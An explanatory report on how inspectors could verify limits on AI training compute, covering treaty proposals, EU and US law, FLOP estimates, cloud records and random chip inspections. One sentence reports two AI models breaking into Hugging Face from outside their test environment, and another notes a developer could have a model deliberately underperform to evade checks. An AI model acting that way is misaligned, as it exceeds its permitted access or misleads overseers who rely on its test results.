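# Verifying compliance with restrictions on AI training

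## What an outside inspector has to establish

Verification of AI training means checking from outside whether a company or a state follows a rule about the AI systems it builds. Many of these rules depend on how much computation the training uses. Some laws impose duties on training above a certain amount, and several draft treaties would forbid training above a set limit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds to the definition that the check must not compromise the developer's secrets or the security of its systems, a condition that accounts for much of the difficulty.

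*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. If the treaty were in force and one of the two governments reported that nobody on its territory had crossed the upper limit, the other would have to decide whether to believe the report. If it believed a false report, it would hold back its own laboratories while its rival went ahead, but if it rejected a true one, the treaty could collapse even though nobody had crossed the limit.

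### Training, chips and FLOP

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. Training sets the weights by running the model on data, measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly, thousands or millions of times over. Inference means using the finished model to produce output, which doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning is a usually shorter process that shapes an existing model's behaviour. It counts as training because it changes the weights.

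Developers do all of this on specialised chips, wired together by the thousand. A cluster is a group of these chips run by one operator, and a data centre is the building that houses it. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. Nvidia's H100, an older data-centre chip that papers on this subject still use as a reference point, performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, while ten thousand reach 10²⁴ in 28 hours.

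There is no settled threshold above which training should be banned. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a threshold for a ban, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The choice greatly changes the inspector's job, since the same ten thousand chips would have to run for more than three years to reach 10²⁷. The draft treaty's threshold is low compared with existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

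An inspector would count computation because it requires chips, which are physical, countable and scarce, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see. The UN board notes that a single company makes about nine tenths of the most advanced chips.

### The Prover's machines and the Prover's records

The literature calls the party under inspection the Prover and the inspecting party the Verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) took these names from computer security. They fit because the Prover may be lying and owns nearly all the evidence that could show it.

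An inspector cannot tell from outside a data centre whether it is doing a forbidden training run or permitted work. Training a model for criminal misuse takes the same hardware as training one for social benefit, and the two differ at most in code and data (Shavit 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*). Harack, Trager and colleagues argue more generally, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, that computation is fungible, meaning that any suitable chip can do a given piece of it, so a satellite picture shows the rough scale of a facility but not what its chips computed. A cluster of ten thousand H100s normally used to answer customers' questions could train a model over the draft treaty's limit in a long weekend. Computing power is in this respect harder to police than uranium, which Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) rate as much less dual-use in *Fingerprinting All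 AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

The Prover's records are not enough to establish compliance, because the Prover writes them. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident training records, assumes an attacker who has full user-level control over the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage, and who could therefore invent any log. Physical measurement is also of limited help. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines electricity use as a side channel, meaning a physical trace that computation leaves behind. The Prover chooses the workload, its input values, the numeric formats, the clock speeds and the idle states, while the Verifier sees only the reading of one meter. Even this limited check assumes that nobody can forge the reading and that the declared work really ran.

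Shavit notes that once a forbidden training run has finished, its owner can copy the weights undetectably and use them on consumer graphics cards. An inspector who finds an illegal stockpile of material can have it destroyed and count what is left, but there is no way to count the remaining copies of a model's weights. The Verifier therefore has to detect the run itself, or a trace of it, early.

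### An adversary who must stay hidden

Anyone analyzing security has to specify what the other side is willing to do. Cryptographers had long assumed either a semi-honest party, which follows the procedure but tries to learn more than it should, or a malicious party, which may do anything. Protection against malicious parties was possible in principle but mostly too slow to use. In 2007 Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed an intermediate assumption, a covert adversary who will cheat by any means available but does not want to be caught. They had in mind companies, institutions and political actors for whom the disgrace would be too damaging. Shavit applied the idea to AI training, with a Prover that may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant.

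Under Aumann and Lindell's guarantee, if a party tries to cheat, the others detect it with at least some probability ε, called the deterrence factor, so some cheating may still succeed. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two copies of an encrypted computation, and the other opens one at random to check it before they use the remaining copy. A party that corrupts one copy has a one-in-two chance of being caught, which rises to nine in ten with ten copies. Under the weakest variant of the definition, the two-copy protocol takes only about twice the work of one that is secure only if everybody follows the rules. Aumann and Lindell explain that ε has to be the probability of detection when a party tries to cheat, because a party that cheats one time in a hundred gives nobody anything to detect the other 99 times.

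The consequence for deterrence is simple arithmetic. Let a successful violation bring the Prover a gain G, and let detection cost it L. A Prover that weighs the two will cheat only if (1 − ε)G is greater than εL, so the Verifier needs

ε > G / (G + L).

If a violator would lose nine times as much from detection as it would gain from the violation, any chance of detection above one in ten is enough to deter it, and the Verifier can work with samples and occasional inspections. No value of ε deters a state that throws out the inspectors and trains openly, because that state has already accepted L. The Verifier does find out at once, though, and Baker and colleagues note that others can presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate. The covert adversary also has to admit inspectors, produce consistent records and keep its engineers quiet, which limits the size of what it can hide.

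G is the weak point of the model. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Daley assumes that neither side expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. If a government does expect that, G far exceeds any sanction, the required ε approaches one, and detection after the AI model exists may deter nobody.

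### Regulators and rival states

Shavit considers two kinds of Verifier, which differ mainly in L. A domestic regulator can impose civil and criminal penalties, require a company to keep records, as financial regulators do, and treat a missing record as an offence. The company cannot expel the regulator, and its employees are subject to the same courts. A fairly weak technical check may therefore be enough, because the law makes L large and gives the regulator other ways to detect violations.

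A rival state has none of this on the Prover's soil. According to Baker and colleagues, it can respond to a serious breach by ending its own compliance, imposing sanctions or export controls, withdrawing security guarantees or shared benefits, or, in the extreme, launching a cyber or military attack. These measures also hurt the state that uses them, so the threat is less believable than a fine. The evidence is also less clear. The Verifier may be unable to tell whether a company acted alone or with its government's support. If the Verifier learns of a violation through espionage, it may keep silent because disclosure could reveal the source, as Harack and colleagues observe. The Prover may also be a government, which could use its intelligence services to attack the monitoring equipment and its police to discourage whistleblowers.

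Between states, then, inspectors have to rely on technical evidence where a domestic regulator could rely on courts. The evidence can fall short of certainty. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that a Verifier might accept. Under a reciprocal treaty, each state sets the level it requires knowing that the other state will hold it to one too.

### Three claims

A promise has to become a statement that evidence could contradict. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, treat this translation of governance goals into checkable claims as a task in its own right. "We will not build dangerous AI" gives an inspector nothing to measure. "No run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP" does, although a run's size is an imperfect stand-in for its danger. Following the subgoals that Baker and colleagues set out, a Verifier who wants to rely on that second sentence has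 to establish three things:

1. The Prover describes its declared runs truthfully.
2. The chips that the Verifier knows about did no other work large enough to matter.
3. The Prover has no hidden chips with which it could carry out a forbidden run.

Baker and colleagues also list a separate check of whether truthfully described work complies with the rule. If the rule only limits FLOP, the inspector compares two numbers, but checking compliance with rules about dangerous data or abilities is a research field of its own.

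A Prover that intends to cheat will choose the claim on which detection is least likely, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest check. A 99% chance of exposing a false declaration is of little use if the chance of finding a hidden cluster is 30%. Baker and colleagues add that the Prover might split a run between known and hidden chips, with each part too small to notice. They propose leaving a margin, for instance by setting the threshold for each check at half the threshold in the rule.

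The Prover's claim to have described its work truthfully is a positive one. An inspector can examine the data, settings and weights, and one failed test refutes the Prover's account. The claims that the Prover has done no other work and has no hidden chips are negative, and Harack and colleagues explain why negative claims put a heavier burden on the Prover. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but no demonstration can prove that a certain team or building does not exist.

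For known chips, an inspector can get around this problem because the chips have limited time. If the Prover can show what a cluster did with nearly all its hours, little room remains for anything else. Shavit's design aims to show that a forbidden run did not happen partly by proving which runs did. Ten thousand H100s can do about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days, so a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use only 1.3% of that. To rule it out, the Prover would have to account for the cluster's computation to within about 1%, but idle hours, crashed jobs and honest measurement error can easily add up to more. If the ban started at 10²⁷ FLOP, the difficulty would disappear for this cluster over the same period, because a forbidden run would need thirteen times as much computation as the chips could do.

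Inspectors have no such total to check hidden chips against unless outsiders counted the chips as they left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem a little differently, into keeping monitored facilities within the rules, tracking new chips and finding concealed ones. They expect the search for concealed chips to fail first as thresholds drop, because a smaller facility looks more like any other building. Success at the other two tasks would not make up for this, because a Verifier that cannot find hidden clusters sees only the computation the Prover chooses to show.

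### What the Prover has to keep secret

Unlimited access would let an inspector settle most questions about declared runs and known chips, but no Prover will grant it. The weights, data and training code that would prove its compliance are also what a competitor would most like to steal, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Daley cites a general version of this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses.

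The conflict is more serious for some checks than for others. Harack and colleagues say it depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond the answer to its question, and how much the rival has already learned by spying. Baker and colleagues judge that a list of who owns which chips reveals less than a record of what the chips did. Yet an army that regards its chips as part of its strength may refuse to say even where they are. Daley adds that better analysis tools do not solve the problem, because they uncover more secrets as well as more violations in the same logs. A state may therefore have good reason to withhold records that it was willing to share a year earlier.

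Any workable method therefore has to satisfy two parties that distrust each other. Cankaya and colleagues require that a device monitoring a data centre's network cables prevent the Prover from slipping significant information past it and prevent the Verifier from using it to extract the Prover's property. One general approach is to let a lot of information into a sealed computer that both sides have examined and let almost nothing out, perhaps a single "pass" or "fail". The Verifier also has secrets to protect, because a Prover that can read the test questions in advance can prepare a model that passes them.

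### Terms for records and proofs

Verification methods share a vocabulary, which one declared run can illustrate. Suppose the Prover trains a model in March and keeps a training transcript, which consists of the data, the settings, the random seeds and the intermediate weights.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from data of any length. Change one document in the March training set and its hash changes; finding a different training set with the same hash is infeasible. A *commitment* is a published hash that fixes data now for checking later. If the Prover publishes the hash of its transcript on the last day of March, it cannot swap in the record of a smaller run when the Verifier asks for the transcript in June. (In practice it mixes in a random string first, so that nobody can guess the contents by hashing likely candidates.)

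A commitment prevents later changes to a record but doesn't show that the record is true, so designers want at least some of the hashes to come from something the Prover cannot secretly alter. Cankaya and colleagues would take them from a network tap, a device that copies or hashes the traffic on a cable. Shavit would have the chip's built-in software occasionally store a weight snapshot, a copy of the weights in the chip's memory at one moment, which the Verifier can later compare with the transcript. The usual way to show that the chip was running that software is *attestation*, a signed statement by a chip about which software it is running. A chip in the March cluster could attest that its snapshot software was active throughout the run. The Verifier can rely on this statement only as far as the chip protects its signing key from the Prover, who has the chip in its building.

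Two properties describe how good a check is. *Completeness* means an honest Prover passes. Repeating the March run on other machines can give slightly different weights, so a check that required an exact match would fail honest developers. Between rivals, avoiding false alarms matters as much as catching cheats, because a thousand checks a year with a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about ten groundless accusations. *Soundness* means a cheating Prover, such as one that trained on twice the data it declared, fails with high probability. Cryptographers usually want the chance of a missed cheat to be negligible, but against a covert adversary, a check that misses half of all cheats may still be worth having.

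A *zero-knowledge* proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For the March run, it could convince the Verifier that training used fewer than 10²⁴ FLOP without the Prover handing over the weights or the data. That would remove the conflict over secrecy, but the proof would cover only that run and would not show what other chips were doing in March.

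## Evidence from existing law: company reports and compute estimates

The laws now in force in Europe and the United States rely mostly on a company's own statement about what it trained, which is simpler evidence than hashes and proofs. Unlike the draft treaty, none of the laws described here forbids a training run because of its size. A company that crosses a threshold takes on duties instead, so it has a reason to understate the size of its training run if it wants to avoid them.

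### What the laws require

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Article 52 also requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of it becoming known that it will. The notification must include the information needed to demonstrate that the model meets the condition.

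Only a company above the compute threshold provides this proof, since a company that judges itself to be below it sends no notification. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company below the threshold must still keep technical documentation covering computation, training time and energy use, which the Commission can request. The study, which outside experts wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the fullest treatment of how a regulator could check these figures.

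The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves took effect. It can demand documents under Article 91 and fine a company whose answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows access to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which keeps their test questions secret. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement. Fines reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on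 the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

As a rough calculation, suppose that hiding a model's size were worth 1% of a year's turnover to a company, that the company kept this gain even when caught, and that the maximum fine of 3% were its only loss. It would then report honestly only if it expected at least a one-in-three chance of detection. The weak point is probably detection rather than the size of the fine. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and it still depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steers the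 Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened complaint channels for the public and for developers who build on other companies' models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and states have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect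 on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

These duties concern how a company manages risk, and none of them produces evidence of how many FLOP a training run used. Illinois has gone further towards outside checking with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. But an auditor could confirm that a company follows its safety framework without recounting its FLOP.

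### Estimating a run from its chips and from its model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to arrive at the number. One starts from the hardware:

C = n × t × h × u

Here n is the number of chips, t is the time they ran in seconds, h is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and u is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieved. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so utilisation for language models is usually between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues.

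The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these P counts only the active ones.

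Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024, to try both. Its technical paper gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, so the second formula yields

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For the hardware method, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, whose peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in the 16-bit format used. The technical paper puts utilisation between 38% and 43%. Taking 40%,

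(3.084 × 10⁷ × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The results differ by about 16%, partly because the simple formula omits some of the computation needed to relate distant words in long texts. A fuller calculation that Erben and colleagues cite gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations. By either method, the model used about four times the European threshold and less than half the Californian one, so the discrepancy doesn't matter legally.

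The match is weaker than independent confirmation, because developers usually calculate utilisation from the same 6PD formula. They count the tokens processed per second, convert them into operations with the formula, and divide by the peak speed of the chips, which gives u = 6PD / (n × t × h). When this is substituted into the hardware formula, everything cancels except 6PD. A company that calculates utilisation this way has therefore reported the same estimate twice, and the agreement shows mainly that its arithmetic is consistent. The comparison is a real test only if someone else measures the utilisation or at least sets bounds on it.

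An example in the Commission's guidelines shows how much an estimate based on chip-hours depends on the utilisation, u. The Commission estimates that training an unnamed language model with one billion parameters took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, using 370,000 chip-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. For the 6PD formula to give the same figure, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other model in the guidelines' list. More likely, utilisation was far below 50%, or the hours included work that the formula doesn't count.

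The hardware figures set an upper limit on the training compute that doesn't depend on trusting u. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, and at that number 30.84 million chip-hours takes 78 days. In that time the chips could have done at most 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full theoretical speed, or 6.6 × 10²⁵ at 60% utilisation. An outsider who had confirmed the number of chips and the dates could be confident that the run stayed below 10²⁶, but Meta is also the source of those figures.

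Access to the finished model's weights would not be enough to determine its training compute either. An evaluator could count the parameters, P, but the weights don't record the amount of training data, D. Two models of the same size may have trained on amounts of text that differ tenfold.

The European Commission (2025) accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and asks the provider to document its assumptions. A company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and crossed the 10²⁵ threshold. A reported figure below the threshold but above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ doesn't establish that the company stayed under it.

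### Checking declared runs and looking for undeclared ones

Erben and colleagues still recommend that regulators require both estimates, because a false account is harder to construct when more numbers have to be consistent. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the permitted gap has to be well above that, but a tenfold gap would let a company report a training run as large as Llama 3.1 405B's as below the European threshold. A regulator could reduce the permitted gap by deriving a third estimate from the electricity used during training. Erben and colleagues concede that such comparisons cannot detect fraud by a company whose numbers are false but consistent. To detect that, the regulator or someone it trusts would need direct access to the hardware.

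They also suggest estimating computation from a model's performance. Larger training runs have tended to produce better models in a fairly regular way, so a model that does much better on tests than its declared computation would predict deserves a closer look. This check costs little and doesn't require access to the company's secrets. However, it will sometimes flag companies that reported accurately, because an unusually good training method can raise test scores just as undeclared computation can. A company can also evade the check by training or prompting its model to do badly on the tests.

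All of this assumes that the developer has declared the training run. Erben and colleagues would look for undeclared runs by starting with the few organisations that have enough chips. A regulator could keep a map of large clusters and their owners, using public statements (Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s), sales reported by chip vendors and, as a last resort, satellite images and energy data. The map needs a lower cut-off than the American order's peak of 10²⁰ FLOP a second, which corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. The 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B had a sixth of that peak, so a register with the order's cut-off could have missed a cluster able to reach four times the European training-compute threshold in eleven weeks.

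An engineer can tell the regulator that a training run took place or that the declared token count is wrong, and either report helps the regulator decide where to look. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protection to people who report violations. Erben and colleagues leave open whether that is sufficient, and they would include staff at cloud companies as well as at AI developers. Such reports are valuable because the developer does not write them, but a regulator cannot schedule them, and the absence of reports is only weak evidence of compliance.

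Overall, they think comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new legal frameworks or international agreements. A regulator can fairly easily check whether the information it receives is consistent, but most of the evidence about undeclared training runs is held by other companies or in other countries.

### Cloud providers as record keepers and verifiers

Many AI developers rent their chips, so the cloud provider holds a second set of records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using these records. It compares the provider's role to that of banks, which governments require to identify customers, keep records and act against money laundering, and to that of airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some.

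As a record keeper, the cloud provider would retain high-level data on how much computation each customer used, much of which it already collects for billing. As a verifier, it would confirm the customer's identity and check the customer's statements against its own data. Suppose a developer reports a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the provider's bills show 16,384 H100s rented as one connected cluster for 78 days. At 40% utilisation, those chips could have done nearly five times the reported computation. The regulator would then have a reason to ask what the rest of the time was used for, without having seen the developer's code or data. Heim and colleagues would also let providers enforce rules, such as by refusing large amounts of computation to a developer without a required licence.

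A customer's bill for rented chips gives only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may also use the chips for experiments or for serving users. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably develop ways to distinguish a large training run from other work using technical data already available to them, though they list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems. Providers cannot determine more detailed facts, such as what kind of data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test, unless they can see the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that secure hardware will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest of their code and data.

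US Executive Order 14110 directed cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to domestic customers, who included most of the leading developers, but the order lapsed before that happened.

For the largest developers, the second set of records may not be independent. Google and Meta run their own data centres, and others have close partnerships with their cloud providers. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computation that a company supplies to itself, so that developers are covered even when they are not another company's customers. That closes the legal gap, but the regulator would still rely on one company's account of its own work. Erben and colleagues add that a determined developer might divide its work among several providers, each of which would see only a part. About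 three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need either cooperation from other governments or the power to enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud provider for data to prove compliance.

### What a count of FLOP leaves out

Even an honest count depends on which operations the rules include, and training has become harder to define. Reinforcement learning is the most important case. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which takes about 2P operations per token, while learning from a token takes 6P. If the model makes ten attempts for each one it learns from, and all are equally long, then for every token it learns from, it uses 20P operations on generation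 and 6P on learning. Inference is then more than three quarters of the total, and a company that applied 6PD only to the tokens used for learning would report 23% of it.

The hardware method captures this work as long as someone counts all the chips. But Erben and colleagues point out that inference runs efficiently on smaller clusters in different places, whereas conventional training needs a large connected one. As inference makes up more of the work in training, tracking only large clusters will miss more of that work. A cluster that appears to be serving customers may also be generating attempts that a model will learn from.

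Text written by one model to train another raises a similar difficulty. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that keeps such synthetic data private must count the computation used to generate it, including samples it discarded. If the data is publicly accessible, the company need not count this computation, because it may be impossible to distinguish the data from other public text. Erben and colleagues would have excluded general-purpose synthetic data, since it remains useful for other models and its origins are hard to audit. One public dataset they mention drew on 17 models, many with undisclosed training compute. An inspector using their definition could get a lower number than a company following the guidelines, even if both counted correctly.

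Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, further weakens the link between a model's ability and the computation used to train it. The European Commission does not count the larger model's training towards the smaller model's total, so the smaller model can stay under the threshold even when much of its ability comes from a training run far above it. The regulator can examine the larger run if the company declared it, but the smaller model's declaration will not reveal an undeclared run.

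Counting a run's computation also requires the run to have a beginning and an end. Some developers update a model continually, adding a little computation each time. It may then be unclear when the two-week period for notification starts, or whether the updated model is a new one. The updates can also be tiny. Erben and colleagues calculate that one stage of preference training for Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama 3.1 405B, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the computation used in the original training. The average test score rose only slightly, but they warn that methods that use this little computation can greatly improve particular abilities that matter for risk.

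Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. Growing budgets also push more models above it. Erben and colleagues estimated that the computation used for leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year. They projected that between 25 and 2,007 models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026, and recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, but the July 2026 text still uses 10²⁵.

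The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that these weaknesses make compute a poor basis for regulation, since smaller models often outperform larger ones and the chosen thresholds have no clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that a threshold is only an easy way to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny, and that it can be applied before a model exists, when there is nothing to test. The AI Act uses its threshold in this way. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or impact, and a company whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

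That is a good defence of the European threshold, provided the regulator learns about the smaller models that matter. It is a much weaker defence of a treaty that bans training above a set size. A run just over the limit would violate the treaty, while a run just under it would remain legal, however capable the resulting model, until the parties agreed on a lower limit. For a European company, a 30% margin of error leads at most to some extra paperwork or a missed evaluation. Under a treaty, it could determine whether a rival state is considered compliant or accused of a violation.

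## Mathematical analysis: how many chips must be inspected

Inspectors can examine a company's chips instead of relying on its figures, but there are far too many to check one by one. Meta's Prometheus data centre had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Under Shavit's 2023 design, each chip keeps a sparse record of its work, so inspectors can check a random sample and still expect to catch a large forbidden training run. The design includes a formula for the sample size.

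### How one chip can expose a whole run

The weights of a large model don't fit in the memory of one chip. Developers split them into pieces, called shards, and each chip stores and updates one shard. Every chip in a training run therefore holds a current piece of the model at all times. Shavit's design relies on this and has four parts:

1. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, freezes the chip at random moments and copies its shard to the Prover's own storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy. It either keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts.
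2. The Prover keeps a training transcript for every run and reports hashes of the transcript that matches each snapshot.
3. The countries that produce chips follow each one from the factory to its owner and keep a directory of who owns which chip.
4. Inspectors draw chips at random from the directory. They compare each chip's serial number with the directory, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They can do this at the data centre, or the Prover can remove the storage and send the chip to a neutral site.

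One snapshot is enough because a shard practically identifies the run that produced it. A shard contains millions or billions of values, which the training data, settings and random seed determine almost completely. Even if each value were rounded to a single bit, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards. The hash prevents the Prover from substituting a different shard, so the Prover has to supply a transcript that leads to the original. A genuine transcript shows how much computation had gone into the model by then. Refusing to supply one counts against the Prover, so a Prover hiding a violation would have to forge a transcript. Shavit treats detecting such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

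The transcripts have to cover small runs too, because a shard alone doesn't reveal the size of the run it came from. This burdens many organisations that will never train a large model. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI laboratories don't use most of the world's AI computing power, so a random sample would often select chips that other organisations use. The Prover also has to store the saved copies of a model's weights until the inspection, and each copy may take terabytes if the model is large.

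If snapshots came on a schedule, the Prover could load harmless weights just before each one. Shavit therefore gives the firmware a tiny chance of taking a snapshot at every clock cycle. If a chip takes f snapshots a day on average, the chance that it takes none in t days is e^(−ft). Shavit's example uses f = 0.1, or one snapshot every ten days, which leaves a 5% chance that a chip takes none in thirty days.

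Frequent snapshots can slow training, because the chips in a training run work in step and freezing one may hold up the rest. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a run on 10,000 chips would stop about 1,000 times a day, or every 86 seconds, and a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every nine seconds. Shavit wants the rate to be as low as reliable detection allows.

### The sampling formula

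A snapshot from early in a run proves nothing, since the Prover could have stopped before reaching the limit. Only snapshots taken after the run has passed the limit are incriminating, and a run that stops just beyond it will almost certainly have left none. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. With H as the limit in FLOP, such a run does at least another H FLOP while every snapshot is evidence of a violation. In each monitoring period the Verifier has to inspect s chips, where

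s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (Tₘ / T)

and

q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| q | Chance that one inspection exposes the run | 0.298% |
| H | The limit, and the least FLOP that the run does beyond it | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| a | FLOP that one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| T | Days that the run takes to do those H FLOP | 365 |
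| C | Chips that the Prover owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | Days in a monitoring period | 30 |
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | about 63 |

H/a is the number of days a single chip would need to perform H FLOP. Dividing this by T gives the number of chips that could do the work in T days, and dividing that by C gives the chance that a randomly drawn chip is one of them. The chance that such a chip took at least one snapshot during a monitoring period is 1 − e^(−fTₘ). The product of these two chances is q. The probability that n inspections all miss is (1 − q)ⁿ, and setting it equal to 1 − p gives n = ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q). Since n covers the whole run, multiplying it by Tₘ/T gives the number of inspections per monitoring period.

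In the example, the Prover has 100,000 H100s and the run needs about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. A randomly drawn chip has a 0.314% chance of being one of the 314, and a 95% chance of holding a snapshot if it is. That makes q about 0.298%, so

n = log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 771.

The Verifier would inspect about 63 chips a month, or 771 a year. (The caption to Shavit's table of results gives T as 30 days, but the published figures come out only with T = 365 and Tₘ = 30. With T = 30 the answer would be 758.)

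T makes so little difference because it nearly cancels out. When q is small, log(1 − q) is close to −q, and with Shavit's values for p, f and Tₘ the formula reduces to

inspections per year ≈ 2.4 × (FLOP that all the Prover's chips could do in a year) / H.

The 100,000 chips could complete nearly 320 runs of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and multiplying that by 2.4 gives about 770 inspections a year. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the number of chips. For the same run, Shavit's table gives 7 a year for an owner of 1,000 chips and about 77,000 for an owner of ten million. Larger runs require fewer inspections. With 100,000 chips, a run the size of GPT-3's in 2020 (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP) requires about 24,300 a year, while one of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP requires 60.

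The approximation also explains why the Prover gains little by training on fewer chips for longer. Each chip is then exposed to more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to a hundred times its length lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, because the same expected number of snapshots is then spread over more chips, and inspectors are more likely to find one.

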